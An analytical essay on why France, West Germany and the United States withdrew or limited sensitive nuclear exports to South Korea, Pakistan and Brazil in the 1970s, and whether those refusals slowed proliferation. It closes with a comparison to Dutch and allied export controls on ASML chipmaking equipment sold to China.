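France, the replacement supplier, accepted India's right to reprocess the used fuel, which Washington disputed, but then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993. Narasimha Rao told parliament that India would not agree, but French fuel still arrived in May 1983. Ten years later, with the arrangement about to end, France decided to stop supplying Tarapur. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that some Indian officials saw this as a way to make India sign the NPT. By then the suppliers, including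 France, required full-scope safeguards for new exports, so India could no longer count on a more lenient seller.

### Which losses were real?

The clearest losses were France's compensation to Pakistan, the American component order in Argentina and the fuel sales to Tarapur. Canada also lost a reactor order in Argentina, which meant less work, whatever the effect on profit. Rivals took the Argentine and Indian business, though the United States had suggested that France supply India. Nobody took over the French contract in Pakistan on the same terms.

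Other costs came later. France settled with Pakistan 14 years after withdrawing from the deal. American fuel sales were also likely to keep falling as new European enrichment plants opened. GAO expected that by the mid-1980s foreign plants could meet all foreign demand then under contract to the US government. American export policy probably sped up the shift to foreign suppliers, but Europe had begun building the plants for its own reasons.

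Several apparent losses would have happened anyway. Mexico disliked Canada's demand for a veto over reprocessing, and Canada was looking for a less intrusive arrangement when it bid to supply four reactors in 1981. Canada also offered to lend Mexico the full capital cost at less than half the market interest rate. In May 1982 Mexico returned all countries' bids unopened because it could no longer afford the reactors.

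West Germany's promise to export no more reprocessing plants probably cost it little for a similar reason. It is known to have dropped only one deal, with Iran, and within two years a revolution had overthrown the government that wanted the plant.

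## Did the refusals slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The refusals probably helped keep South Korea from building a bomb, and they closed one of Pakistan's two routes to a weapon. Pakistan succeeded by the other route, using copied centrifuge designs and Chinese help. Brazil kept its German contract but could not get centrifuges, so it built its own in secret. It renounced nuclear weapons after military rule ended. Statistical studies link sensitive nuclear help to the spread of weapons, but they do not directly measure the effect of refusing it.

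### Pakistan's second route

Pakistan was already working on uranium enrichment when France withdrew from the reprocessing contract in 1978. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the enrichment consortium Urenco. He offered his services to Prime Minister Bhutto after India's 1974 nuclear test and returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge designs. By the summer of 1976 he was running his own laboratory.

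An enrichment plant for weapons needs thousands of centrifuges, and Pakistan could not make all the parts. Khan's buyers ordered them in Europe and North America, often through front companies. Many of the parts, such as the inverters that the suppliers had left off their trigger list, had ordinary industrial uses, so exporters often needed no licence.

China supplied much of the rest. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that from 1981 to 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working.

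The date of Pakistan's first bomb depends on the definition. Khan said Pakistan could have exploded a device by the end of 1984, while Kroenig dates the first assembled weapon to 1990. Pakistan first tested on 28 May 1998, about two weeks after India had tested again.

Losing the French plant probably delayed Pakistan's plutonium program by much longer. The country's first reactor for making weapons plutonium, at Khushab, did not start up until 1998. As late as 2015, the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported that Pakistan might be completing the Chashma plant by itself.

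### The Khan network

Khan later used his suppliers and designs to sell enrichment technology abroad. Pakistan and Khan distributed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from 1987 to 2002, according to Kroenig. Libya also received a weapon design. The network fell apart after Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya in October 2003. Libya gave up its program that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

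This was the most harmful result of Pakistan's centrifuge program for the rest of the world, but the dates do not support blaming the refusals for it. Khan copied the designs and set up his laboratory while France was still defending its contract. At most, the French withdrawal may have strengthened Khan's position at home, since the reprocessing plant belonged to a rival agency, Pakistan's atomic energy commission.

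### South Korea after the French plant

President Park suspended the whole South Korean weapons program in December 1976, eleven months after giving up the French plant. The CIA report that the Nautilus Institute describes gives reasons besides American pressure. Park saw no immediate need for a bomb, and his weapons team had performed poorly. About 50 people had worked on the warhead, and the group "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence".

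American reassurance may have mattered too. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers in the demilitarized zone. The United States responded with warships and daily practice runs by B-52 bombers, which was more than Park had expected.

South Korea lost a Belgian supplier as well as the French one. In 1975 it was negotiating to buy a small plant from Belgium for making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel. The CIA thought the plant could separate enough plutonium for one nuclear device a year. The United States and Canada used their leverage over South Korea's reactor financing to stop that sale as well. By 1978 South Korea could get a reprocessing plant only by building one itself, and the American and Canadian vetoes on reprocessing still applied.

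These obstacles became more important in 1977, when President Carter ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons and ground troops from South Korea. Park then had a stronger motive for a bomb than in 1975, but no source of plutonium. He let his missile engineers resume work in September 1977, and they began test-firing a modified American missile the following April. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of current work on weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing, but it found that former weapon designers had moved to research on high explosives, work that would help if the program resumed.

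An assassin killed Park in October 1979. His successor, Chun Doo-hwan, scrapped what remained of the program around 1981 to win support from President Reagan. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that some of its scientists had nevertheless separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000.

### Brazil's secret program

Brazil is a different kind of test, because West Germany went ahead with the sale and refused only the centrifuges. From the late 1970s, the Brazilian navy developed its own centrifuges outside safeguards. In 1987, 12 years after Brazil signed the contract with West Germany, President José Sarney announced that the country could enrich uranium.

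The air force had also drilled a deep shaft suitable for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region. President Fernando Collor closed it in a public ceremony in 1990. The next year Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites and to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, and in 1998 Brazil joined the NPT.

Foreign controls slowed Brazil's enrichment work, but they do not explain why it gave up the option of a bomb. By the time it did, civilians had replaced the generals and relations with Argentina had improved. Brazil also never had Pakistan's reasons for wanting a weapon. Patti and Spektor write that Brazil's military rulers resented limits on the country's technology and did not worry that rejecting the NPT might alarm Argentina.

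### Does sensitive help spread weapons?

Kroenig tested this on data from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as having received sensitive assistance if a more advanced state helped it with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, or gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material. He used a hazard model, which estimates a country's chance of getting its first weapon in a given year. The model covered 156 countries and 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year) and accounted for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade.

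Countries that had received sensitive nuclear help had about eight times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons that otherwise similar countries had, an increase of 711 percent. Among the 18 countries with weapons programs, the increase was 338 percent. When Kroenig compared recipients only with the non-recipients most like them, the increase was more than 1,200 percent.

These figures rest on few cases. Of the nine countries that got weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three in turn, but it is imprecise. For the 18 countries with programs, his standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.1 to about 17 times the risk.

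Kroenig also did not test what happens when a supplier refuses. He counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974, when it made its deal with France. Recipients keep that status permanently, so France's withdrawal four years later does not change his data.

His list of recipients suggests that a single reprocessing plant raised the risk by less than the average figure. Five countries (Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Egypt and Algeria) received help only with reprocessing, and none has built a bomb. China, Israel and Pakistan each received at least two kinds of help. France, for example, gave Israel a large reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design, and let Israelis watch its nuclear tests. The plants that suppliers refused to sell in the 1970s would have come with inspectors but no bomb designs.

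### Is civilian help dangerous too?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) studied a much wider trade, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased the risk. India, for example, used a donated research reactor in its weapons program. If the finding is right, the suppliers of the 1970s restricted too little.

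*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) includes responses from four critics, Kroenig among them, and Fuhrmann's reply. Kroenig and Fuhrmann already differed in their original studies. Kroenig left out reactors, scientific exchanges and fuel services because he considered them less relevant to a weapons program, while Fuhrmann concluded that any nuclear assistance can be misused.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, also challenges Fuhrmann, pointing out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller counted reactors instead of agreements, using 6,198 country-years from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction started weapons programs in 0.51 percent of years, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries.

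Most of that gap disappeared once Miller allowed for wealth and industry. The odds of starting a weapons program were still 40 percent higher in countries with reactors, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Countries that sought weapons while they had a nuclear power program also did not succeed much more often than those without one. Four of nine countries with a power program got weapons, compared with three of eight without.

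Miller's results support the distinction suppliers made in the 1970s between power reactors and sensitive plants. They do not address Fuhrmann's point about India, because Miller left out research reactors.

### The problem of comparing buyers

A government that wants a bomb has good reason to seek a reprocessing plant, so countries that buy one may go on to build weapons even if the plant doesn't help them. Kroenig reduced this problem by looking separately at countries with weapons programs and by matching similar countries, but researchers cannot match countries on their leaders' private intentions.

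Suppliers are most likely to refuse the buyers they distrust most, so refused buyers could end up with more bombs than other buyers even if every refusal slowed the buyer down. A refusal may also make a buyer try harder in secret. Simply comparing what happened to refused buyers and other buyers would mix these effects.

For Pakistan, a fair comparison would start from a history in which France finished the Chashma plant. India would still have tested in 1974, and Khan would still have had his laboratory. The answer would then depend on several things nobody can observe:

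- whether Pakistan would have broken its safeguards agreement, since inspectors would have watched the plant and the Karachi reactor that was to supply its fuel
- whether it would have spent less on centrifuges if it had a working reprocessing plant
- whether China would have offered the same help
- whether the United States would still have restored aid to Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan

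A rough calculation shows how much the first of these matters. If the plant had opened in 1981, and Pakistan had broken the agreement at once and needed two years to build a bomb, it would have had one in 1983. In that case, the French withdrawal delayed Pakistan by one year using Khan's date of 1984, or by seven years using Kroenig's date of 1990. If Pakistan had instead respected the agreement, the plant would not have given it a bomb, so the withdrawal would have caused no delay.

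### Did refusals push programs into hiding?

R. Scott Kemp, who studies centrifuges, thinks governments rely too heavily on restricting technology, according to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). Miller, citing Kemp's work, explains that a country with modest technical skills can build centrifuges by itself, without a reactor, and that they are easy to hide. Most countries that developed them independently did so undetected.

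Buyers can also get around export controls. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that these controls don't account for how smugglers adapt, so governments are always reacting to the smugglers' previous method. Khan's purchases of parts that weren't on the control lists fit this description.

Iraq shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a hidden program. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly turned to uranium enrichment. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program there, and thought Iraq could have a bomb by the 1990s only if someone soon sold it a large reactor. Miller writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended its program in 1991. But the lack of foreign help also slowed Iraq down. According to Kroenig, it tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods without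 success before settling on a fifth technique.

Miller's data show that outsiders do find hidden programs harder to judge. He examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. The assessments underestimated progress 52 percent of the time for countries without a nuclear power program, but only 15 percent of the time for countries with one. However, the declassified assessments may not be representative, and nearly half of those covering countries with power programs overestimated progress.

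This supports Kemp's warning but applies less well to the buyers of the 1970s. South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil all had power reactors or were building them, so American intelligence was already watching. Inspectors could not enter Pakistan's centrifuge plant, but Miller finds that American agencies generally judged the country's progress correctly or overestimated it. American officials knew enough to cut off aid in 1979, so the main failure was one of policy. They restored the aid two years later because they gave priority to getting Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

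Brazil also fits poorly with the view that refusals cause secrecy. It started a secret program even though it had a contract for German plants. The refusal of centrifuges may have contributed, but Brazil's rulers had wanted to keep the option of a nuclear explosive long before that.

### What the extra time was worth

A delay helps only if something changes before the buyer succeeds. *Frustration and Delay* (2019), an article by the political scientist Koch, examines the secondary effects of restricting supply, including how controls slow programs. In her later book, she stresses that programs move haltingly from a first decision to a finished weapon, with many further decisions along the way, according to the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024). A refusal that adds years therefore gives opponents more chances to stop the program and makes it more likely that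 a new leader will take over before it is finished.

As Park's program struggled, opposition to it grew. By late 1975 South Korea's economic planners, electricity company and foreign ministry were resisting it because they feared it would damage the alliance with the United States. After Park died, a leader who needed American approval came to power. In Brazil the delay lasted until civilians took power. Pakistan also changed leaders, but each new government still faced India as a rival, and the program continued.

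The effect of pressure also depends on how threatened it makes the buyer feel. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, drew on more than 8,000 country-years from 1945 to 2012 and found that the most common forms of coercion were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. She recommends reducing a country's desire for weapons rather than its ability to build them. In South Korea, the American show of force in 1976 reassured Park, but Carter's withdrawal plan alarmed him again.

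Suppliers had the most influence where they kept selling reactors and fuel. By 1978 South Korea had committed about $5 billion to light-water reactors, largely with American credit. Taiwan, which had received some French help with reprocessing, was in a similar position. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Suppliers lacked this influence over Pakistan because it had only one small reactor.

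## Why did governments accept the losses?

These decisions had several motives. Dependence on the United States roughly explains how the buyers behaved, since South Korea, which was more dependent, gave way while Pakistan and Brazil did not. It does not explain the sellers' behavior. West Germany relied on American troops but kept its contract, while France, which had its own bomb, gave up two. Business interests explain the sellers' decisions better, and politics inside each government explains much of the timing.

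### Three explanations that could be wrong

Scholars usually explain nuclear restraint by security, commerce or alliances. Each explanation makes a prediction that the cases can contradict:

- Security: a government refuses to sell a sensitive plant when the buyer's bomb would restrict its own armed forces. States that can send forces far abroad should refuse, and states that cannot should sell.
- Commerce: a government refuses when the plant brings in little money, or when refusing protects a better business. It should hold on to a sale that carries orders it cannot replace.
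- Alliance: buyers and sellers give way to a patron, meaning a stronger state that protects or finances them. The most dependent should yield first.

### Does a bomb get in the seller's way?

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig used a new data set of sensitive nuclear transfers to study why states provide such help. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most and found no support for economic motives.

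Kroenig's theory has three parts, according to Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets*. A state much stronger than the buyer is less likely to provide nuclear help, because a bomb would limit what the stronger state's forces could do in the buyer's territory. A state is more likely to help a buyer that shares its enemy, because the bomb would constrain that enemy. Superpowers can send forces anywhere, so every new bomb threatens them, and they press other suppliers to refuse. In remarks at the Cato Institute, Kroenig added that allies with their own bombs depend less on a powerful state's protection.

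Superpower pressure belongs with the alliance explanation. If it counts as security, French interests can explain a French sale and American interests can explain a French cancellation, so no French decision could contradict the theory.

France had little prospect of using force against South Korea or Pakistan, so the theory predicts that it would sell to both, and it signed both contracts. But French military reach did not grow between 1976, when France signed its agreement with Pakistan, and 1978, when it withdrew. French leaders' beliefs did change, and they now expected proliferation to reduce France's influence. That is a security motive, but it concerns France's international standing rather than its military reach.

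A common enemy does not explain the sale to Pakistan either. Kroenig's later book, also called *Exporting the Bomb*, has a chapter on French help to Israel, and Egypt was an enemy of both countries. Pakistan's enemy was India, with which France had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1951.

Evidence from the Middle East is mixed. An Iranian bomb would have alarmed some of France's partners there, and France refused to sell Iran a reprocessing plant. But it went ahead with a reactor for Iraq that used weapons-grade fuel.

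West Germany fits this explanation well because it had no military role in South America that a Brazilian bomb could disrupt. Hilfrich writes that Bonn was "perfectly content" to leave the military side of the deal to the United States.

In another article, Kroenig compared two explanations for why great powers oppose proliferation. The first is that they object to their enemies getting the bomb and worry less about friends. The second is that they object wherever they can project military power, whether the country is a friend or not. The second fits US behavior better, because Washington was on good terms with South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil and still opposed the sensitive plants in all three. But it does not explain why Washington pressed South Korea so much harder than Brazil, which American forces could also easily reach.

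Iran is a harder case for the theory, because American military reach should have led to a firm refusal. In May 1976 the Ford administration proposed an agreement that might have let Iran reprocess American-supplied fuel in its own plant. According to Cleary, the United States would first have had the option of buying back the used fuel, and Kissinger insisted that it would always do so. The concession still divided the administration. The United States softened its refusal because Iran was a close partner and was expected to buy six to eight American reactors, in a program that officials valued at $6.8 billion.

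Superpowers have also helped other countries develop the bomb. In a review of Kroenig's book, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the Soviet Union gave China's program extensive material help until the two countries fell out. He adds that the United States in effect accepted that British work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance excludes the British case.

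Kroenig asks which states provide sensitive help, while the question here is why governments that had agreed to provide it in the 1970s stopped. Even if his theory correctly predicts which states sell, it may also do little to explain these cancellations.

### Cheap plants and better businesses

The commercial explanation works best for France. The South Korean plant was worth little compared with the reactors France hoped to sell there, and France could sell reprocessing at La Hague to foreign utilities for years. The explanation fits France's sale to Pakistan less well. A government guided by money would have refused before signing, when refusing would have cost almost nothing. France instead signed, defended the sale for two years, withdrew, and eventually paid compensation.

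Commercial interests also explain why West Germany kept its deal with Brazil. Sarkar notes that the government treated nuclear exports much like any others in its export-led economy. The nuclear industry was also losing its home market because of protests. In February 1975, as the talks with Brazil reached a critical phase, demonstrators occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine. Kraftwerk Union had few other places to find work.

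This does not necessarily conflict with Kroenig's finding about economic motives. The sensitive plants were never the main source of revenue in the Brazilian contract, but the Germans believed that they would not get the reactor orders without them. A study that measured only the profit from the plants would find little and miss the reason for the sale.

The United States gave up domestic reprocessing when it was already a bad business, which fits the commercial explanation. But two other American decisions contradict that explanation. The Ford administration threatened to withhold credit for South Korea's purchase of an American reactor while French firms were offering to sell it theirs. In 1978 Congress imposed export conditions that could have driven away existing customers. The losses turned out to be modest, but Congress could not have known that when it voted.

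American officials also saw exports as a way to control buyers, which makes their commercial and security motives hard to separate. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), an interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Joseph Nye recalled the hope that selling peaceful technology would give Washington some leverage over how buyers used it. Sarkar found State Department officials making a similar argument in 1974, that if the United States did not supply the reactors, another country would, perhaps with weaker safeguards. They were sincere about nonproliferation, but their argument also served Westinghouse's commercial interests.

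### Competition in the nuclear market

A seller's willingness to refuse a sale also depends on what its rivals will do. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that suppliers mainly want market share, because a firm without customers cannot pursue any other goal. Buyers can then play suppliers off against each other. Suppliers compete on price and quality, but also by relaxing the conditions on use, and these looser conditions help a weapons program.

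India used competition between suppliers to get better terms in the 1950s. In 1951 France agreed to work toward a research reactor that the French atomic energy commission would have controlled. Indian officials let other governments know that they were considering more than one foreign partner, which worried the British. In 1955 Britain gave India a reactor design that was better than the French one and left India with more control.

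In Gheorghe's theory, the great powers can stop this by organizing the sellers into a cartel with common rules. They do so most easily when they are few and their rivalry is mild. She argues that the Cold War rivals were too hostile to do it until the mid-1970s, when relations improved enough for them to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, and only two from 1975 to 1990.

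The drop is real but is based on very few cases. Seven states in 30 years is about one every four years, so 16 more years at that rate would have brought between three and four new nuclear states. If they had appeared at random at that rate, there would still have been about a 28 percent chance of two or fewer.

The cartel explanation also accounts for the general trend better than for the individual contracts. Gheorghe writes that the group barred its members from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them, but the guidelines called only for "restraint" and did not cover signed contracts. France concluded its agreement with Pakistan about two months after the guidelines took effect, and West Germany sent Brazil the blueprints a year after that. South Korea lost its plant because of separate pressure from the United States and Canada.

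Her argument is stronger for the sales that suppliers renounced in advance. France stopped offering reprocessing plants and then urged West Germany to do the same. Each could give up the business more easily if the other would not take it. A cartel with weak rules may therefore still have helped by giving rivals a forum to learn what the others would do.

### Which buyers gave way?

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that Washington stopped West Germany from seeking its own bomb in the 1950s and 1960s by threatening to withdraw military protection. Such a threat works only if the ally depends on its patron's forces and believes that the protection will continue if it complies.

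South Korea met both conditions. It relied on American troops and weapons, and the United States was its top trading partner and held much of its debt. American officials offered continued nuclear cooperation if Seoul cancelled the plant.

Pakistan met neither condition. The United States had embargoed arms to Pakistan after its 1965 war with India, and Pakistan had turned to China for weapons. Washington lifted the embargo in 1975, but few arms followed. Kissinger saw that this created a problem for his offer of attack aircraft, because Pakistan was receiving so little that a complete refusal to sell it arms would change almost nothing. He was also unwilling to withhold all military aid, remarking in July 1976 that "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia."

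Brazil did not rely on American troops, and its leaders saw fuel guarantees from Washington as another form of dependence. The alliance explanation therefore fits all three buyers.

Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions, once it became credible in the late 1970s, deterred most states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programs. The states that started programs anyway had less to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed therefore makes the policy look less effective than it was.

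In a roundtable on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, published by the online security studies forum ISSF, reviewers largely accepted the book's argument about deterrence. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the book implies there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today without American policy. Deterrence is hard to prove when it keeps a country from ever starting a program. South Korea is a useful case because it did start one, and its officials said at the time what they were afraid of losing.

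### The wrong seller gave way

Among the sellers, France yielded and West Germany kept its contract, the opposite of what the alliance explanation implies. West Germany depended more on the United States. It had no nuclear weapons, hosted American troops on the front line of the Cold War and bought American reactor fuel. France had its own nuclear force and had taken its troops out of NATO's military command in 1966.

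Sarkar concludes that the United States had more success with France than with West Germany because it had something to offer France in return, and few such "carrots" for West Germany. H-Diplo's *Article Review 942* (2020) suggests that "nuclear bribery" would be an equally accurate name for the bargains with France. On this account, France's cooperation looks more like its side of a trade than obedience to a patron.

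American pressure on France had some effect. Gheorghe quotes an American cable from October 1975 that describes the Americans "pounding their fist on the table" to get France to agree to withdraw from the South Korean sale if somebody compensated it. But a French official had volunteered almost the same terms in June, so this pressure may not have changed much. The National Security Archive writes that France left the Pakistani project "partly in response to U.S. encouragement", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

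### Why threats worked in Seoul and not in Bonn

Washington told Seoul exactly which loan was at risk, but it did not tell Bonn specifically what it could lose.

One reason is that carrying out a serious threat against West Germany would have hurt the United States. American troops in West Germany defended Western Europe, which Washington wanted to defend for its own sake. Cleary suggests that the two countries' reliance on each other made American threats less believable. The United States had already withdrawn some troops from South Korea for other reasons, so Park could easily imagine the rest leaving.

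American politicians saw the US troops in Germany as possible leverage. In June 1975 Senator John Pastore complained that the Senate's majority leader had satisfied the Germans by agreeing to drop that year's proposal to bring troops home from Europe, and that the Germans were now giving Brazil "the capability to make a bomb". Kissinger decided not to use either the troops or American dealings with the Soviet Union to pressure the Germans.

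The demand on South Korea also fit the rest of American policy better than the demand on West Germany did. A South Korean bomb could have upset relations with China and the Soviet Union and made war in Korea more likely, so stopping it served almost everything else the United States wanted in the region. With West Germany, nonproliferation competed with other issues. When Ford and Schmidt met in May, July and October 1975, they talked about the economy, oil and European security, but not about Brazil.

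South Korea would also have borne much of the danger from its own bomb. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Park that a small arsenal could not deter the Soviet Union and would give Moscow a justification for threatening South Korea with nuclear weapons. The United States could not make the same argument to Schmidt, because a Brazilian bomb would not have put West Germany at similar risk.

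During a policy review in the summer of 1976, Kissinger warned that if allied suppliers would not follow an American initiative voluntarily, the United States would "either have to coerce them or jeopardize our non-proliferation policy". He thought it should avoid any strategy that could lead to that choice. According to Hilfrich, Kissinger and others in the State Department also believed it would be wrong to force the allies.

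This was a real concern, because a failed threat would have damaged the alliance and left the sale in place. But avoiding the choice also made other allies harder to convince. Park and his advisers had watched Washington tolerate Israel's nuclear program and hoped that it would tolerate theirs.

Carter was more willing to quarrel, and said in May 1977 that he would pursue nonproliferation "even at the risk of some friction with our friends." His public campaign probably made Schmidt more determined, and Hilfrich quotes a historian who calls it "counterproductive". This shows that public pressure is weak without a definite threat. Carter did not make such a threat, so his experience doesn't show whether one would have worked, but the CIA thought that intense pressure might.

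Bell et al. (2023) describe a growing consensus that nonproliferation has been a core part of American grand strategy since the Second World War. The German case fits that view only if a core goal can rank below another. In 1975 and 1976 Washington wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it wanted a working alliance with Bonn more.

The United States could not easily repeat its success with South Korea today. In the 1970s it pressured buyers through the reactors, loans and enriched fuel it supplied, but it had lost most of that leverage by the early 2010s as other suppliers took over the market. Gheorghe is more optimistic about the years after the Cold War, when the United States was the only superpower and persuaded suppliers to tighten their rules. The two judgments concern different kinds of power. The United States lost its hold on the nuclear trade but kept its troops abroad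 and its economic weight, and it had needed both kinds of power to succeed with South Korea.

### Congress, ministries and pride

American domestic politics affected how seriously each government took American pressure. Congress made the threat to South Korea credible, because it could block the reactor loan whatever Kissinger wanted. In Bonn, the role of Congress made a real objection easier to dismiss. Genscher told foreign officials that the criticism of the Brazilian deal came from the struggle between Congress and the president after Watergate, the scandal that had brought down Nixon, and that foreign policy sometimes served as a pretext for testing which side was stronger.

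The division of responsibilities among West German ministries also favored exports. Sarkar found that the economics ministry issued the export licences and the research ministry represented West Germany at the IAEA, and both opposed tighter controls. The foreign office had skeptics, but its chief negotiator was not one of them. In France the state ran the industry, so Giscard could change policy from the top once he had created a council that he chaired. To do the same, Schmidt would have had to overrule ministries, banks and private firms whose views he shared.

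National pride made concessions harder to make when they looked forced. German politicians of all parties resented American lecturing, including some who thought the Americans had a point. Genscher told Washington in March 1977 that the less his government appeared to be under pressure, the more flexible it could be. The concessions governments made fit this pattern. South Korea postponed its plant instead of cancelling it, France let Pakistan make the announcement, and West Germany gave up future sales two months after it had defied Carter over Brazil.

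Ford and Carter did not need to disguise the American decisions in this way, because no foreign government was asking for them. Both presented restraint as leadership, around the time of an election in which nuclear policy was an issue.

### The cases against the explanations

The table separates the decisions within each case, because a government sometimes gave up one thing and kept another.

| Decision | Security | Commerce | Alliance | Domestic politics |
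|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea drops the French plant, 1976 | Hit for the US, which had troops there; miss for France, which let the sale go | Hit for France, which kept its chance to sell reactors; miss for the US, which risked a reactor sale | Hit: Seoul depended on American troops and credit | Hit: Congress could block the loan, and a postponement saved face |
| France withdraws from Pakistan, 1978 | Miss: French military reach had not changed | Mixed: the plant was small, but cancelling cost more than refusing | Mixed: American bargains helped, but only after two years | Hit: Giscard had taken control from the exporters |
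| West Germany keeps Brazil, 1977 | Hit: a Brazilian bomb would not restrict German forces | Hit: the industry could not replace the orders | Miss: the most dependent seller resisted | Hit: the export ministries and public opinion favored the deal |
| West Germany renounces future reprocessing sales, 1977 | Miss: its military position had not changed | Hit: the promise cost little | Mixed: France may have mattered more than the US | Hit: the decision looked voluntary |
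| The US stops reprocessing at home, 1976–77 | Hit: it wanted others to give up plutonium | Hit: reprocessing was a poor business | Does not apply: the US had no patron | Hit: both candidates wanted a nuclear policy |
| Congress tightens export rules, 1978 | Hit: the rules covered friends as well as rivals | Miss: the rules put exports at risk | Does not apply | Hit: Congress distrusted the executive's case-by-case decisions |

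Domestic politics can explain every case, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because every government has a rival, an election or a stubborn ministry to point to afterward. The explanation would count for more if somebody had used it to predict the decisions in advance. The explanations based on commerce and alliance could more easily have been proved wrong, so the cases they don't fit are informative. Commerce fails mainly where the United States put its own sales at risk, and alliance fails where the patron would not use its power.

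Four cases cannot show how much each motive mattered. Even if we treat security, commerce and alliance as either present or absent, they can combine in eight ways, and four cases can cover at most half of them. The cases also influenced one another, so they are closer to one episode than to four separate tests. France was the seller in two of them, the United States applied the pressure in all three cases with foreign sellers, and the German renunciation followed the French.

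These contracts are also an unusual sample, because historians know about them from the files Washington left when it objected. If a firm never proposed a sale because it expected a refusal, or a government quietly turned down a buyer, there may be no record to study. Leaving out those cases could make restraint look rarer and more dependent on American pressure than it was.

None of these cases includes a seller that depended on American protection, as West Germany did, but had a profitable home market like France's. Such a seller would be the most useful comparison. If it had cancelled a signed contract, commerce would better explain West Germany's resistance. If it had refused to cancel, national pride or the weakness of American threats would look more important.

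## How do the allied controls on chipmaking equipment compare?

The Netherlands today comes close to both depending on American protection and having plenty of business elsewhere, a combination that none of the nuclear sellers of the 1970s had. Since 2019, usually after American pressure, it has restricted which chipmaking machines its largest company, ASML, may sell to China. ASML has still grown quickly, because chipmakers elsewhere need its machines to meet the demand for AI. In late 2026 the Dutch government was trying to stop a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would force it to restrict sales much further.

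### What the machines do

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching tools then cut the pattern into the material underneath, deposition tools add new films, and inspection tools check for defects. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Engineers use a simple formula:

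finest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k depends on the rest of the process. If k is 0.28, an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33 can print lines about 11 nanometres wide. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can print lines about 40 nanometres wide. A factory can print finer lines with them by splitting one pattern over several passes, but each pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

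Only ASML makes EUV machines. It also sells most immersion DUV machines, where its only rival is Nikon of Japan. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate the equipment for most other important steps in chipmaking. A newcomer would have to copy these companies' suppliers as well. ASML's machines, for example, depend on optics from Zeiss in Germany and light sources developed in San Diego.

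China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has never had an EUV machine. It has made processors for Huawei, including AI chips, by using older immersion DUV machines in repeated passes. The controls have slowed China's production of AI chips and made it more expensive but have not prevented it, so the dispute has moved from EUV machines to DUV machines.

### How the controls tightened

| Date | Government | Measure |
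|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Does not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, after American lobbying |
| October 2022 | United States | Bars American tools, parts and staff from Chinese factories that make advanced chips |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines |
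| October 2023 | United States | Claims control over two older ASML models if they are going to advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends its rules to more foreign-made equipment, but exempts the Netherlands and Japan |

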